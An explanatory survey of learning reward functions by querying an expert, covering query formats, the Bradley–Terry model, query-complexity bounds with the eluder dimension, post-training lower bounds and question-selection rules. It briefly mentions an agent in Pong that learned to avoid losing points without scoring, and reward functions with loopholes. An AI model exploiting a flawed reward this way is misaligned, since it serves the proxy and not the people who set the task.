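# Learning a reward function by querying an expert: how many answers are needed and what they can specify

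## What is a reward query, and what is assumed about the expert who answers it?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. Each action the agent takes in its environment earns a number, called the reward, and training shifts the agent towards actions that earn more. Chess and video games come with a reward, but for most other tasks people find it hard to write one. *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lindner, 2023) gives the example of self-driving cars, where the reward has to weigh safety, comfort and efficiency, and where many published reward functions miss important attributes or contain loopholes.

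An agent can learn a reward function by querying an expert instead of having one written for it. A reward query is a question about how good some behaviour is. The expert who answers it may be a person, a program that holds the true reward, or a model trained on human judgements. Human answers take time and money, so much of the research is about how few an agent needs.

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes are unknown. The robot has only four moves on a small grid with walls, where there is a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. More food is always better, and the robot may ask the person to rate any item.

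The robot's position is the state, and each move is an action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions: for every state, it gives the probability of each action. One run of a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions, and the return is the total reward along it. Many papers discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1 and average over chance events, which gives a policy π the expected return

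G(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

The regret of π is G(π*) − G(π), where π* is the best policy.

Suppose the person would rate the cherry 2, the apple 5 and the corn 3, with no discounting. The walls and the move limit leave two sensible routes, which both collect the cherry and miss the pear. One goes on to the apple, for a return of 7, and the other to the corn, for a return of 5, so a robot that fetches the corn has a regret of 2. Ratings of the apple and the corn are enough to choose between the routes, whereas learning all the person's tastes would take four ratings. The two routes are the candidate policies, meaning those that could still be optimal given the answers so far. The method that Lindner and colleagues propose chooses its questions by comparing such candidates.

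Reward queries differ from ordinary active learning, in which a program selects examples for a person to label in order to train an accurate predictor. Lindner points out that the aim is to learn a good policy rather than a reward function that is accurate everywhere. The agent also has to explore before it has any behaviour to ask about.

### The query protocol

In round i the agent poses a query qᵢ, receives an answer yᵢ and adds the pair to its data. It then refits a reward model, a learned function that predicts the expert's judgement of behaviour outside the data, and optimises its policy against those predictions with any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Training never uses the true reward, but researchers who know it can use it afterwards to compute the regret of the finished policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues,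 2023) describes this alternation of reward learning and policy training as the generic algorithm of the field. Recent work such as *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) still repeats the cycle of query, answer and update until the budget runs out.

Methods differ in when the agent asks its questions. In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, Kong and Yang (2023) have the agent first explore without a reward by seeking out unfamiliar situations. It then asks about a few of the situations it recorded and computes a policy without acting again. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) run exploration, questions and policy training at the same time. They also tried asking all the questions at the start, with poor results. In the video game Pong, the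 agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. Early clips come from an almost untrained policy, so answers about them give little information about skilled play. Kong and Yang's ordering avoids this problem only if the exploration phase has already reached the states that matter to a good policy.

The protocol developed over about a decade. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, in which a trainer watches the agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The agent learns to predict these signals and takes the action with the highest predicted approval. The trainer decided when to give feedback, and the agent made no queries. Tetris agents trained this way cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game. Earlier methods took far longer to reach that level,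 though some cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014) let the agent decide when to ask. A robot hand requested a rating of its grasp only when its reward model was uncertain. In three separate trials, it learned to lift a box with 6, 12 and 27 ratings; a thumb joint failed midway through the last trial. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first presented at a 2016 workshop, subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward for every answer. Christiano and colleagues then applied the approach to deep neural networks. With 700 comparisons of short clips, their agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks.

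### Kinds of question

The food robot asks the expert to rate a single state with a number. Kong and Yang's agent shows the expert a state and an action, and the expert replies "good" or "bad". Daniel and colleagues had their expert score a whole grasp from −1000 to +1000. Christiano and colleagues showed people two clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Raters could also call a tie, which counted as half a vote for each clip, or decline to compare the clips, which excluded the pair from the training data.

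These formats make different demands on the expert and the agent. Kaufmann and colleagues note that a person who rates one item at a time has no reference point and must rely on memory to stay consistent. In a comparison, each item serves as a reference point for the other. Judging a long stretch of behaviour gives the expert more context, but the agent must then work out which moment led to the judgement. The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues also covers corrections and comments in plain language.

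Despite the differences, Lindner and colleagues show that many of these queries fit one formula,

y = c₁r(s₁) + c₂r(s₂) + … + noise,

a weighted sum of the rewards of the states in question. A state rating has one term with weight 1. A trajectory score has weight 1 on every state visited. A comparison has weight +1 on the states of one trajectory and −1 on those of the other. For the two food routes the comparison gives (2 + 5) − (2 + 3) = 2, and the cherry cancels. A comparison of the two routes therefore spends nothing on the item they share.

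In language-model training, the prompt is the state and the response is the action (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In the usual query, the expert chooses between two responses to the same prompt.

### The Bradley–Terry model

A person who chooses between two clips returns a choice, not a number like the 2 above, and may choose differently another day. To get from choices back to rewards, an algorithm needs a rule that links them. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that the expert prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is

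P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))),

where R is the return. For the apple route (7) against the corn route (5) this is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. Asked a hundred times, the person would pick the apple route about 88 times. A difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 4 gives 98%, and equal returns give an even split. Only the difference counts, so returns of 107 and 105 would produce the same answers as 7 and 5.

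In this model, unlike elsewhere, larger rewards represent a more consistent expert as well as stronger preferences. If every food were worth ten times as much, the difference would be 20 and the person would almost never choose the corn.

Training uses the formula to infer rewards from choices, by searching for the reward model that makes the recorded choices most probable. The penalty for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the model assigns the two routes rewards of 7 and 5, the penalty is 0.13 when the person picks the apple route and 2.13 when they pick the corn route. A single careless answer to an easy question therefore has a large effect on the fit. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the rater answers at random 10% of the time. This assumption lowers the predicted probability of choosing the apple route from 88%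 to 84%, and keeps it from exceeding 95% however large the difference in reward.

### Three costs

Query complexity is the number of answers an agent needs to learn a policy of a stated quality. It is one of three measures of the resources a method uses, and a method can be low on one but high on another.

Answering queries takes human time. The contractors whom Christiano and colleagues hired typically took three to five seconds per comparison, which came to between half an hour and five hours per task. The agent takes far more actions, called environment steps, than it makes queries. Kong and Yang cite practical work with roughly 100 to 1,000 queries and about a million steps. No person could keep up with an agent that asked about every step. Most work on reward queries accepts a large number of steps in exchange for few answers. Lindner and colleagues assume that environment steps are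 easy to obtain, but concede that in many applications they are not. A simulated robot can attempt a task a million times, but the arm in the grasping experiment made only about 150 attempts per trial.

The third cost is the computation needed to choose good questions. On simulated robotics tasks, the method of Lindner and colleagues took about 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 20 for simpler ways of choosing. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on what the expert charges. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the computing for one Atari game cost about $25, and that 5,000 comparisons, about five hours of labour, cost about $36 at the US minimum wage of the time. They concluded that reducing the number of answers further was already bringing diminishing returns. A specialist at $100 an hour would cost $500 for the same five hours, so reducing the number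 further would still be worthwhile.

### What the results assume about the expert

Theorists replace the expert with an oracle, an idealised expert whose answers follow a stated rule. The rule may be Bradley–Terry, or the true score plus bell-shaped noise, as in the grasping work. In Kong and Yang's version, the expert calls a state-action pair z "good" with probability f*(z), independently each time, and the true reward of z is 1 exactly when f*(z) exceeds one half. This defines the correct answer as the one the expert would give most often, so the oracle can make random mistakes but cannot be consistently wrong.

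The expert must also answer each yes-or-no question correctly with probability at least 1/2 + Δ, where the margin Δ is greater than zero. An expert who is right at least 80% of the time on every question has Δ = 0.3. If the errors are independent, the majority of three such answers to the same question is right about 90% of the time. For an expert who is right 55% of the time (Δ = 0.05), the majority of three answers is right only about 57% of the time.

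A fixed margin and the Bradley–Terry model make different assumptions about the expert. Under Bradley–Terry, an expert comparing two trajectories whose returns differ by 0.01 chooses correctly 50.25% of the time. A margin of 0.3 on every comparison would require the returns in every pair to differ by at least 1.39. So a guarantee that relies on a margin does not apply to Bradley–Terry comparisons unless something rules out pairs with nearly equal returns.

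The reward model must be able to represent the expert's answers, a condition theorists call realizability. In the grasping experiment, the model received only the forces at the fingertips, so it could not represent a preference that did not affect those forces. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports simulations in which accuracy levelled off where the reward model could no longer express the true reward, and better-chosen questions did not help. The expert's attention is also limited, so Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, dispute the usual assumption that human input covers everything that matters for a task. They add to each query an explanation of which features to look at, which improved the recovered reward in their user study.

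Finally, the standard results assume that the expert answers by standards that are fixed before the first question and that the agent cannot change. Knox and Stone doubted this in 2009. They suspected that trainers expect more as the agent improves, but had not tested it. Krueger and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that answers arrive immediately and that the agent can ask only about what it is doing at that moment.

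### Simulated experts

In most experiments, the queries are answered by a program that has access to the true reward, not by a human expert, and the agent is not given the reward itself. Programs are used because real human input makes it prohibitively expensive to evaluate many algorithms quickly, according to *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) surveyed 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half tested their algorithm on anyone other than the researchers themselves.

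The simplest simulated expert always prefers the clip with more true reward. *RIME* (2024) describes the common departures from this. One expert declares a tie when the difference in reward is small, a second skips the question when both clips earn little, a third gives more weight to the end of a clip, and a fourth flips the correct answer with a fixed probability. An expert that flips one answer in ten has a margin of 0.4 over chance on every question.

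A scripted expert follows a fixed, known rule. Good results with one are evidence that an algorithm works under those assumptions, but not that people satisfy them. Few studies compare scripted experts with people directly, and their results are mixed. On the robotics tasks of Christiano and colleagues, human answers were between half as useful as scripted ones and equally useful, except on one task with a four-legged robot, where they were more useful, apparently because the raters were told to favour an upright posture. On most of the Atari games, human answers worked about as well as scripted ones or slightly worse, and often gave results similar to those from 40% fewer scripted answers. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one of the algorithms compared did markedly worse with scripted answers than with human ones.

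## How many answers does an agent need to find a good policy?

Kong and Yang proved an upper limit on the number of answers an agent needs from an idealised expert who labels state-action pairs "good" or "bad". The limit depends on how complicated the expert's standards are and how reliably the expert applies them, but not on the size of the environment or how close to optimal the policy must be. The lack of dependence on closeness to optimal is surprising, because an agent that observes its rewards directly from the environment, as is usual, needs more observations the closer its policy must be.

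### Explore first, then ask

Each run, or episode, lasts H time steps, and each time step has its own reward function, which gives every state-action pair a 1 or a 0. During the exploration phase, which lasts many episodes, the algorithm replaces the reward with a bonus for state-action pairs that the agent has rarely tried. When there are finitely many states, the main part of this bonus is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits, so it is a tenth as large for a pair tried 100 times as for a pair tried once. Before each episode, the agent uses the transitions recorded so far to compute which policy should collect the most bonus, then follows that policy.

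Researchers call this reward-free exploration. It produces a pool of recorded state-action pairs for each time step. The same pool can be reused for many tasks, each with its own set of questions. The pool can also come from old logs. The number of questions then stays the same, but the quality of the policy depends on how well the logs cover what an optimal policy would do.

The agent then decides what to ask. It starts from a class F of functions that might describe the expert, where f(z) is the chance that the expert calls the pair z "good". For each pair in the pool it computes the largest disagreement among plausible functions,

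b(z) = max |f(z) − f′(z)|,

where f and f′ range over all functions in F whose squared differences on the questions already chosen add up to at most a constant β². It puts the pair with the largest b on its list of questions, recomputes b and repeats.

Suppose the person in the food example calls an item good with probability (1 + w₁·sweetness + w₂·crunch)/2. The cherry has sweetness 1 and crunch 0, the corn has 0 and 1, and the apple has 0.6 and 0.8. Enough questions about the cherry give an accurate estimate of w₁ but no information about w₂. Disagreement is then largest for the corn and about four-fifths as large for the apple. After enough questions about the corn, the agent doesn't need to ask about the apple or any other food described by these two features.

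The formula for b does not involve the expert's answers, so the agent can write the whole list of questions before the expert answers any of them. The expert can then work through the list in one sitting. The drawback is that the agent cannot use early answers to choose later questions.

After collecting the answers, the agent picks the function f in F that minimises the sum of (f(z) − answer)², counting "good" as 1 and "bad" as 0. It then replaces this function with a close neighbour from a finite grid. Kong and Yang include this step to simplify the proof and expect that a finer analysis would make it unnecessary. The agent assigns reward 1 to every pair with a value above one half and 0 to every other pair. Finally, it plans a policy from the recorded transitions and the learned reward.

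### The eluder dimension

The number of questions depends on how many times the answer to a new question can remain uncertain given the earlier answers. Kong and Yang measure this with the eluder dimension of the class F, which is the length of the longest list of situations where, for each entry, F contains two functions that nearly agree on all the earlier entries but differ noticeably on that one.

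*Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) compares the eluder dimension to the dimension of a vector space, which is the length of the longest list of vectors in which none is a linear combination of the earlier ones. In the food example, the list has essentially two entries, cherry and corn, however many foods there are. If each food had its own unrelated rating, the list would contain every food. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2022) notes that for linear functions of d features, the eluder dimension is at most about d times a logarithm. The logarithm appears because "nearly agree" needs a tolerance.

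The eluder dimension assumes the least helpful order of questions, so it can overstate how many answers an agent needs. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) discusses threshold functions, which are 0 up to some point on a scale and 1 from there on. For example, a heater might have 1,000 settings, and the expert might like every setting from some unknown point upwards. If the agent asks about the settings in order from the bottom, each answer of "bad" leaves the next setting uncertain, so the eluder dimension is 1,000. The agent could instead find the point in ten questions by halving the range each time, provided that the expert never errs.

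The eluder dimension can be much larger for neural networks. Many are built from ReLUs, functions that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Li and colleagues proved that even for a single ReLU applied to a weighted sum of d features, the eluder dimension can grow exponentially with d. A bound based on this measure is therefore not very informative for the deep reward models that most practical systems use.

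### The bound

Write dim for the complexity of F. Strictly, this is the larger of the eluder dimension and a second measure, which reflects how many distinguishable functions F contains. For linear functions of d features, both are about d. Kong and Yang proved that, with high probability, the agent finds a near-optimal policy after about

H · dim² / Δ²

queries, up to constants and logarithms, where Δ is the expert's margin. The factor H arises because the agent learns a separate reward function for each time step.

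The main step of the proof limits how often the agent can ask a question on which plausible functions disagree by more than some level x. Each such question goes into the first group whose members leave it open. No group can hold more than dim questions, by the definition of the eluder dimension. If none of m groups leaves a question open, then for any two functions that differ by more than x on that question, the squared differences on each group must sum to more than x². The total over all m groups is then more than m·x², but for plausible functions it can be at most β², so m cannot exceed β²/x². The agent can therefore ask at most (β²/x² + 1)·dim questions with disagreement above x.

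To guarantee that the expert's true response function stays among the plausible ones, the algorithm must set β² to about dim, again up to logarithms. With x = Δ/2, the limit is roughly 4·dim²/Δ² questions. Because the agent always asks where disagreement is largest, after that many questions no pair in the pool has a disagreement above Δ/2. The fitted function is therefore within Δ/2 of the truth on every pair in the pool, and moving to the grid adds at most another Δ/2. The truth is always more than Δ away from one half, so the fitted function falls on the correct side of one half and every pair in the pool receives its correct reward.

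The table gives dim²/Δ² for a single time step, before constants and logarithms.

| Margin Δ | Expert is right at least | dim = 10 | dim = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% of the time | 1,100 | 4,400 |
| 0.1 | 60% of the time | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.05 | 55% of the time | 40,000 | 160,000 |

If each answer takes four seconds, 1,100 answers take a little over an hour and 40,000 take about 44 hours. A more reliable expert can therefore save more time than choosing questions more cleverly.

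The bound on the number of answers does not depend on ε, the regret allowed in the final policy. Because the reward is either 0 or 1, the agent can learn it exactly, and the margin ensures that a finite number of noisy answers is enough. Any remaining regret then comes from the agent's imperfect knowledge of how the environment responds to its actions, and only more exploration reduces it. With S states and A actions, the number of episodes grows as H⁴SA/ε². Reducing the allowed regret from 0.02 to 0.01 therefore takes four times as many episodes but no extra questions.

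Kong and Yang compare this with ordinary reinforcement learning, which needs at least about dim²/ε² observations of the reward, where dim now covers the environment as well as the reward. For dim = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is a million observations, compared with 1,100 queries per time step at a margin of 0.3. The advantage disappears when the allowed error ε is larger than the margin.

Kong and Yang do not prove that fewer queries would fail. In *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) studied a related problem in which situations arrive one by one and a noisy expert, when asked, names the correct action. Their upper limit on queries has the same form as Kong and Yang's, d² divided by the squared margin for linear functions of d features. They also proved that, in the worst case, any method with a comparable guarantee on its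 mistakes needs a number of queries that scales with something like the eluder dimension. When the situations come from a fixed distribution instead of an adversary, a smaller quantity called the disagreement coefficient can replace the eluder dimension. Kong and Yang name methods of this type as a next step, so fewer queries than their count may be enough.

### The simulation

Kong and Yang tested the algorithm in a random environment with two time steps, 20 states and five features, at a margin of 0.05. After exploring for 2,000 environment steps, the agent needed about 70 queries to reach a regret of 0.02 and about 150 to reach 0.01. An agent that drew its questions at random from the same pool needed about 200 to reach 0.02. All results are averages over 100 runs.

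For this environment, the formula gives 2 · 5² / 0.05², or 20,000 queries, more than a hundred times what the agent used. The theorem requires every reward in the pool to be correct, while the simulated agent only had to reach a low average regret, and a wrong label on a pair that no good policy visits does not increase regret. The simulation also does not show the independence from ε, since halving the regret took about twice as many queries. With so few queries, some of the learned rewards were still wrong.

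The comparison of 150 queries with 2,000 environment steps also needs care, because Kong and Yang fixed the 2,000 steps in advance and did not look for the smallest number that would work. The environment was tiny. With a fixed starting state, ten actions at the first step and three at the second, the agent could meet at most 70 different state-action pairs. The 150 queries therefore included repeats, and choosing queries well largely meant deciding which pairs to ask about several times, since the answers were noisy.

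Regret was lower when the margin was larger. With 100 queries, it averaged 0.05 at a margin of 0.02, 0.02 at a margin of 0.05, and 0.005 at a margin of 0.1.

### What happens without each assumption

**The expert's response function belongs to F.** The theorem gives no bound without this assumption. If it fails, the fit approaches the member of F that best matches the answers, but that member may be on the wrong side of one half for some pairs, however many answers the agent collects. A larger F is more likely to contain the response function but raises dim, and the number of queries grows with the square of dim.

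Kong and Yang state that dim is also about d for logistic models, where the chance of "good" is a logistic function of a weighted sum of features, but this estimate leaves out a dependence on the size of the weights. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, proved that for such models the dimension can grow exponentially with the norm (length) of the weight vector. With the constants in their theorem, this growth exceeds d only once the norm reaches the hundreds, so the result doesn't apply to moderate weights. Still, large weights describe an expert who almost never wavers, and one would expect such an expert to be the easiest to learn from. They remove the exponential growth by measuring the dimension only among functions close to the true one. They developed this method for agents that learn from observed costs, and nobody appears to have applied it to reward queries.

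The algorithm assumes that the agent knows the margin, but this assumption is easy to drop. The agent can guess a margin of 1/2, run the algorithm and check whether the fitted function stays clear of one half on the whole pool. If it doesn't, the agent halves the guess and reruns the algorithm. For a true margin of 0.05, the agent stops at the fifth guess, 1/32. If it discards the earlier answers each time, it uses about 3.4 times as many queries as it would if it knew the margin.

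**A margin exists.** This assumption matters far more, because the smallest margin anywhere determines the bound. Suppose the person calls the cherry good 80% of the time and the corn good 20% of the time, a margin of 0.3 on both. The linear model then implies that they call the apple good 44% of the time, which reduces the margin to 0.06 and raises the bound 25-fold. If sweetness and crunch vary continuously, the probability of calling some food good will be arbitrarily close to one half, so there is no margin. In the simulation, Kong and Yang created the margin by deleting the states that violated it.

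They also analyse a weaker condition that allows near-ties but requires them to be rare. Under any policy, the chance of meeting a pair whose preference probability is within x of one half must be below c·x^α, for some constant c and an exponent α between 0 and 1. The query bound then depends on the accuracy ε again, growing as (1/ε⁴) to the power 1/α. Even in the best case, α = 1, halving the regret multiplies the queries by 16 and the exploration by only four. Under this condition, the theory no longer explains why an agent should need fewer answers than environment steps.

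Sekhari and colleagues impose a smaller penalty for near-ties. Their query count is the number of near-ties encountered plus the usual bound for everything else, so a few near-ties add only a few queries. Their expert names actions rather than rating them, so the result does not transfer directly, but it suggests that Kong and Yang's penalty for near-ties may be larger than necessary.

**The result assumes that the reward is 0 or 1.** Kong and Yang extend it, with the same formula, to rewards with evenly spaced levels 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. The expert's average answer must then stay at least Δ away from every boundary between levels. The boundaries are 1/n apart, so Δ has to be smaller than 1/(2n), however careful the expert is. With n = 10 the margin is below 0.05, which for dim = 10 means more than 40,000 queries per time step. A continuous reward has no such boundaries. Approximating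 one by levels about ε apart would make the margin shrink with ε, and the number of queries would again grow as 1/ε².

**The features are non-negative.** This assumption applies only to environments with too many states to visit, where the agent predicts transitions from d features. The proof uses it to show that the learned reward is correct on states outside the pool. Non-negative features can be rescaled into probabilities over d hidden states, so that each transition passes through one hidden state. A reward function that is correct on many recorded samples from a hidden state is then probably correct on new ones. Without the assumption, the agent can still label its pool with the same number of queries, but the proof no longer shows that the learned reward is correct elsewhere. Even with the assumption, the number of episodes contains the factor d⁵·dim³, which is 100 million when both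 are 10.

An environment with finitely many states avoids this problem. Every pair the agent has tried has a correct label, and the planning step assigns every untried pair the highest possible value, regardless of the learned reward.

The theorem also assumes that the expert's errors are independent, so asking about the same pair again always provides new evidence. A later section examines this assumption.

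### When good behaviour is hard to find

Kong and Yang's agent can reach the relevant behaviour through exploration, which requires no queries. In language-model training, reaching that behaviour is often the hard part, and the number of queries can become very large even if the expert never errs.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies how to improve a base model, a language model that has already learned to imitate text. A response consists of N tokens (pieces of text) from a vocabulary of k, and each prompt has exactly one correct response. A reward query always returns 1 if the submitted response is correct and 0 otherwise. Policy-gradient methods sample responses and raise the probability of those that earn a reward.

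The number of queries depends on how often the base model already finds the correct response. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu express this through the likelihood quantile Q(ε). If the base model's chance of a correct response is above 1% on all but the hardest tenth of prompts, then Q(0.1) is 0.01. They proved that in the worst case every learning method needs at least about

1 / (γ² · Q(ε))

reward queries to bring its error rate on new prompts below ε. In the example, that is 100/γ² for an error rate of 10%. The symbol γ is also a margin, but it measures how clearly a linear rule separates the correct next token from the others and has nothing to do with the expert's reliability. A variant of policy gradients nearly matches the lower bound, with about (1/Q(ε) + 1/ε)/γ² queries.

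On prompts where the base model does no better than random guessing, Q(ε) falls to 1/k^N. In one of their experiments, with k = 32 tokens and N = 128 positions, k^N is about 10¹⁹². More imitation training may not raise Q(ε). They proved that, in the worst case, a base model trained on too few examples to reach error ε by imitation alone has a Q(ε) no better than guessing.

A more informative expert helps. If the expert checks the response after every token, the agent can find the correct tokens one at a time, and the factor k^N shrinks to about N·k, or 4,096 in the same experiment. On four of the 32 kinds of prompt in that experiment, the base model had a chance below 10⁻¹² of responding correctly. Training on about four million responses with a verdict only at the end of each did not raise that chance for any of the four, while verdicts after every token raised their average chance.

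Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared Qwen3-8B, a language model trained for reasoning, with its base version on 500 mathematics problems. On the hardest problems, neither model produced a correct answer in 64 attempts. They take this to suggest that the training did not extend the range of problems the model could solve, but 64 attempts are too few to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand chance of success from zero.

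These lower bounds are compatible with Kong and Yang's theorem. In the class of rewards where exactly one of M responses is correct, learning that a response is wrong rules out only that response. The eluder dimension is therefore M − 1, and Kong and Yang's approach would need just as many queries. Their theorem guarantees few queries only when an answer about one situation carries over to many others. The two settings also differ in whether exploration requires queries. Kong and Yang's agent explores first and asks later, so greater accuracy requires more environment steps rather than more queries. In post-training, the learner can find out whether a response is good only by having it checked, so exploration uses queries, and their number grows with 1/ε even though every answer is correct.

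Some of the difficulty comes from restrictions on how the learner may use the language model. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (Rege, 2026) considers a long chain of steps in which the model slightly favours the correct token as long as every earlier token was correct, and guesses at random after the first mistake. With two possible tokens, a 60% chance of the correct one and 50 steps, a learner that must start each response from the beginning needs about 25 billion samples just to distinguish two models that differ at the last step, with a two-thirds chance of being right. If the learner may return to a partial response and sample the next token there, it can recover the whole chain with 95% confidence from about 17,300 samples. These samples are the counterpart of environment steps, since they come from the model and require no expert.

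A base model that often succeeds does not guarantee fast learning either. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage by the average number of samples the base model needs to produce an optimal response. If that number is 6, scoring 120 responses to a prompt and keeping the best gives an optimal response at least 95% of the time. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, can do far worse from the same starting point. Huang and colleagues constructed a case in which the average reward rises steadily while the probability of the optimal response falls almost to zero, and recovery then takes exponentially many training steps. They assume exact gradients, as if an expert had scored every possible response at every step, so more answers would not help.

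Penalizing distance from the base model does not prevent the collapse, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy is too weak to stop the early decline. Huang and colleagues proved that it helps to penalize distance from the most recent policy instead, updating that reference point at regular intervals. For models that learn only the weights on fixed features, the number of samples and training steps needed then depends on the base model's coverage, as it does when the learner keeps the best of many responses.

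## Which question should the agent ask next?

An agent usually has far more possible questions than the expert has time to answer. A hundred recorded clips make 4,950 possible comparisons, and the expert may have time for only a few hundred. A selection rule, which researchers call an acquisition function, scores every possible question, and the agent asks the one with the highest score. Kong and Yang scored each question by the largest disagreement among plausible descriptions of the expert. Most other rules start from a probability distribution over rewards, called the posterior, which the agent updates after each answer. These rules differ mainly in whether the agent tries to learn the reward everywhere or only as much of it as it needs to choose a policy.

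Choosing questions at random requires no posterior and almost no computation, so another rule is worth using only if it does better. Suppose the food robot asks for ratings in a random order without repeating a question. Only the apple and the corn affect its choice of route, and it needs 3.3 ratings on average to cover both. With 100 foods, of which only two matter, it would need about 67.

### Rules that aim to learn the reward

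*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) proposed asking for the comparison that rules out the most candidate rewards. It models the reward of a trajectory as a weighted sum of features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the centre of the lane. After each answer, the agent multiplies the probability of every possible set of weights by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer. The total probability lost in this step is called the volume removed. The agent does not know the answer in advance, so it picks the comparison for which the smaller of the two possible losses is largest, a rule that *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) states formally. In a driving simulation in the 2017 paper, this approach learned the reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions.

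*Asking Easy Questions*, by Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, identified a flaw in the rule. Let p be the chance that the expert prefers clip A, averaged over the posterior. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the answer "A" removes a share 1 − p of the volume and the answer "B" removes a share p. The score is the smaller of these, which is largest when p is one half. But p can be one half either because half the candidate rewards rate A clearly higher and half rate B clearly higher, or because every candidate reward rates the clips as equal. Two identical clips therefore receive the highest possible score, although the answer gives no information. Bıyık and colleagues argue that the rule works in practice only because optimisation programs tend to stop at some other question before they reach this useless one. When Lindner and colleagues tried the rule, it often got stuck.

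Bıyık and colleagues replace the volume removed with the information gained about the reward:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the reward).

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit when two answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term is the agent's uncertainty about what the expert will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew the reward, because the expert's answer to a hard question is unpredictable. For two identical clips, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. If the expert would certainly give one answer under half of the candidate rewards and the other answer under the other half, the gain is 1 bit.

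Their example is a household robot that does not know how fast its owner wants it to reach for a plate. Every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the preferred one. Volume removal makes the robot ask the owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which the owner can hardly tell apart. If the reward falls by 1 for every metre per second away from the preferred speed, and the owner answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, this question yields about 0.007 bits of information. Under the same assumptions, asking about 2 and 8 metres per second yields about 0.76 bits, roughly a hundred times as much. People in their user study also found the questions chosen by information gain easier to answer.

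The agent looks only one question ahead, but this loses little information. If it chooses from a finite list and asks three times as many questions as the best possible sequence contains, it gains at least 95% of that sequence's information about the reward. This guarantee does not cover the return of the final policy.

This method needed a reward with only a few weights so that the agent could sample from the posterior. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, extended active comparisons to rewards that are not weighted sums of features. They used a Gaussian process, which gives each state's reward a mean and a variance, on the assumption that similar states have similar rewards.

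For a Gaussian process and numerical answers with equal noise, the rule simplifies to asking the question whose answer has the largest variance. In the food example, if the robot is equally unsure about all four foods, all four questions tie. The robot is as likely to begin with the cherry as with the apple, and it needs 3.3 ratings on average to cover both foods that matter. Choosing by information about the reward therefore takes as many ratings on average here as choosing at random.

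In *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024), the designer specifies which property of the behaviour matters, such as the ranking of trajectories, and the agent learns the reward only as far as it affects that property. Many rewards with different parameters rank all trajectories in the same order, so answers that only distinguish between those rewards have no practical use.

### Rules that aim to find a good policy

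In *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015) score a question by how much its answer would change the policy. They were teaching a real robot to grasp, and saw that under standard rules the robot could ask for ratings of behaviour it had already abandoned. Such a rating improves the reward model but cannot improve the policy. Under their rule, called expected policy divergence, the agent assumes an answer to a question, adds it to the data, computes a new policy and measures how far it is from the current one. The agent then asks the question whose answer would change the policy most. A rating of the cherry would never change the food robot's route, so the robot would not ask for it.

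The agent has to compute a new policy for every question it considers, so choosing one question from the 4,950 comparisons above would take 4,950 rounds of policy training. Because of this computation, Lindner and colleagues could use the rule only in small environments.

A large change of policy is also not necessarily an improvement, since two very different routes may have the same return. Scoring a question by an assumed answer can also miss its value. The version that Lindner and colleagues tested assumes an optimistic answer. Suppose the robot knows that the corn rates 3.5 and expects the apple to rate 4, with a standard deviation of 1, so it plans to fetch the apple. An optimistic rating of 5 would not change this plan, so the question about the apple scores zero, even though there is a 31% chance that the apple rates below 3.5 and the robot has chosen the wrong route.

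*APReL* (2021) presents a software library for comparing selection rules, including maximum regret, a rule by Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020). The agent starts with a list of candidate rewards and the best policy for each. It looks for two policies that each do badly under the other's reward and asks the expert to compare them. The score of a pair is the probability of one reward, times the probability of the other, times the sum of the two regrets.

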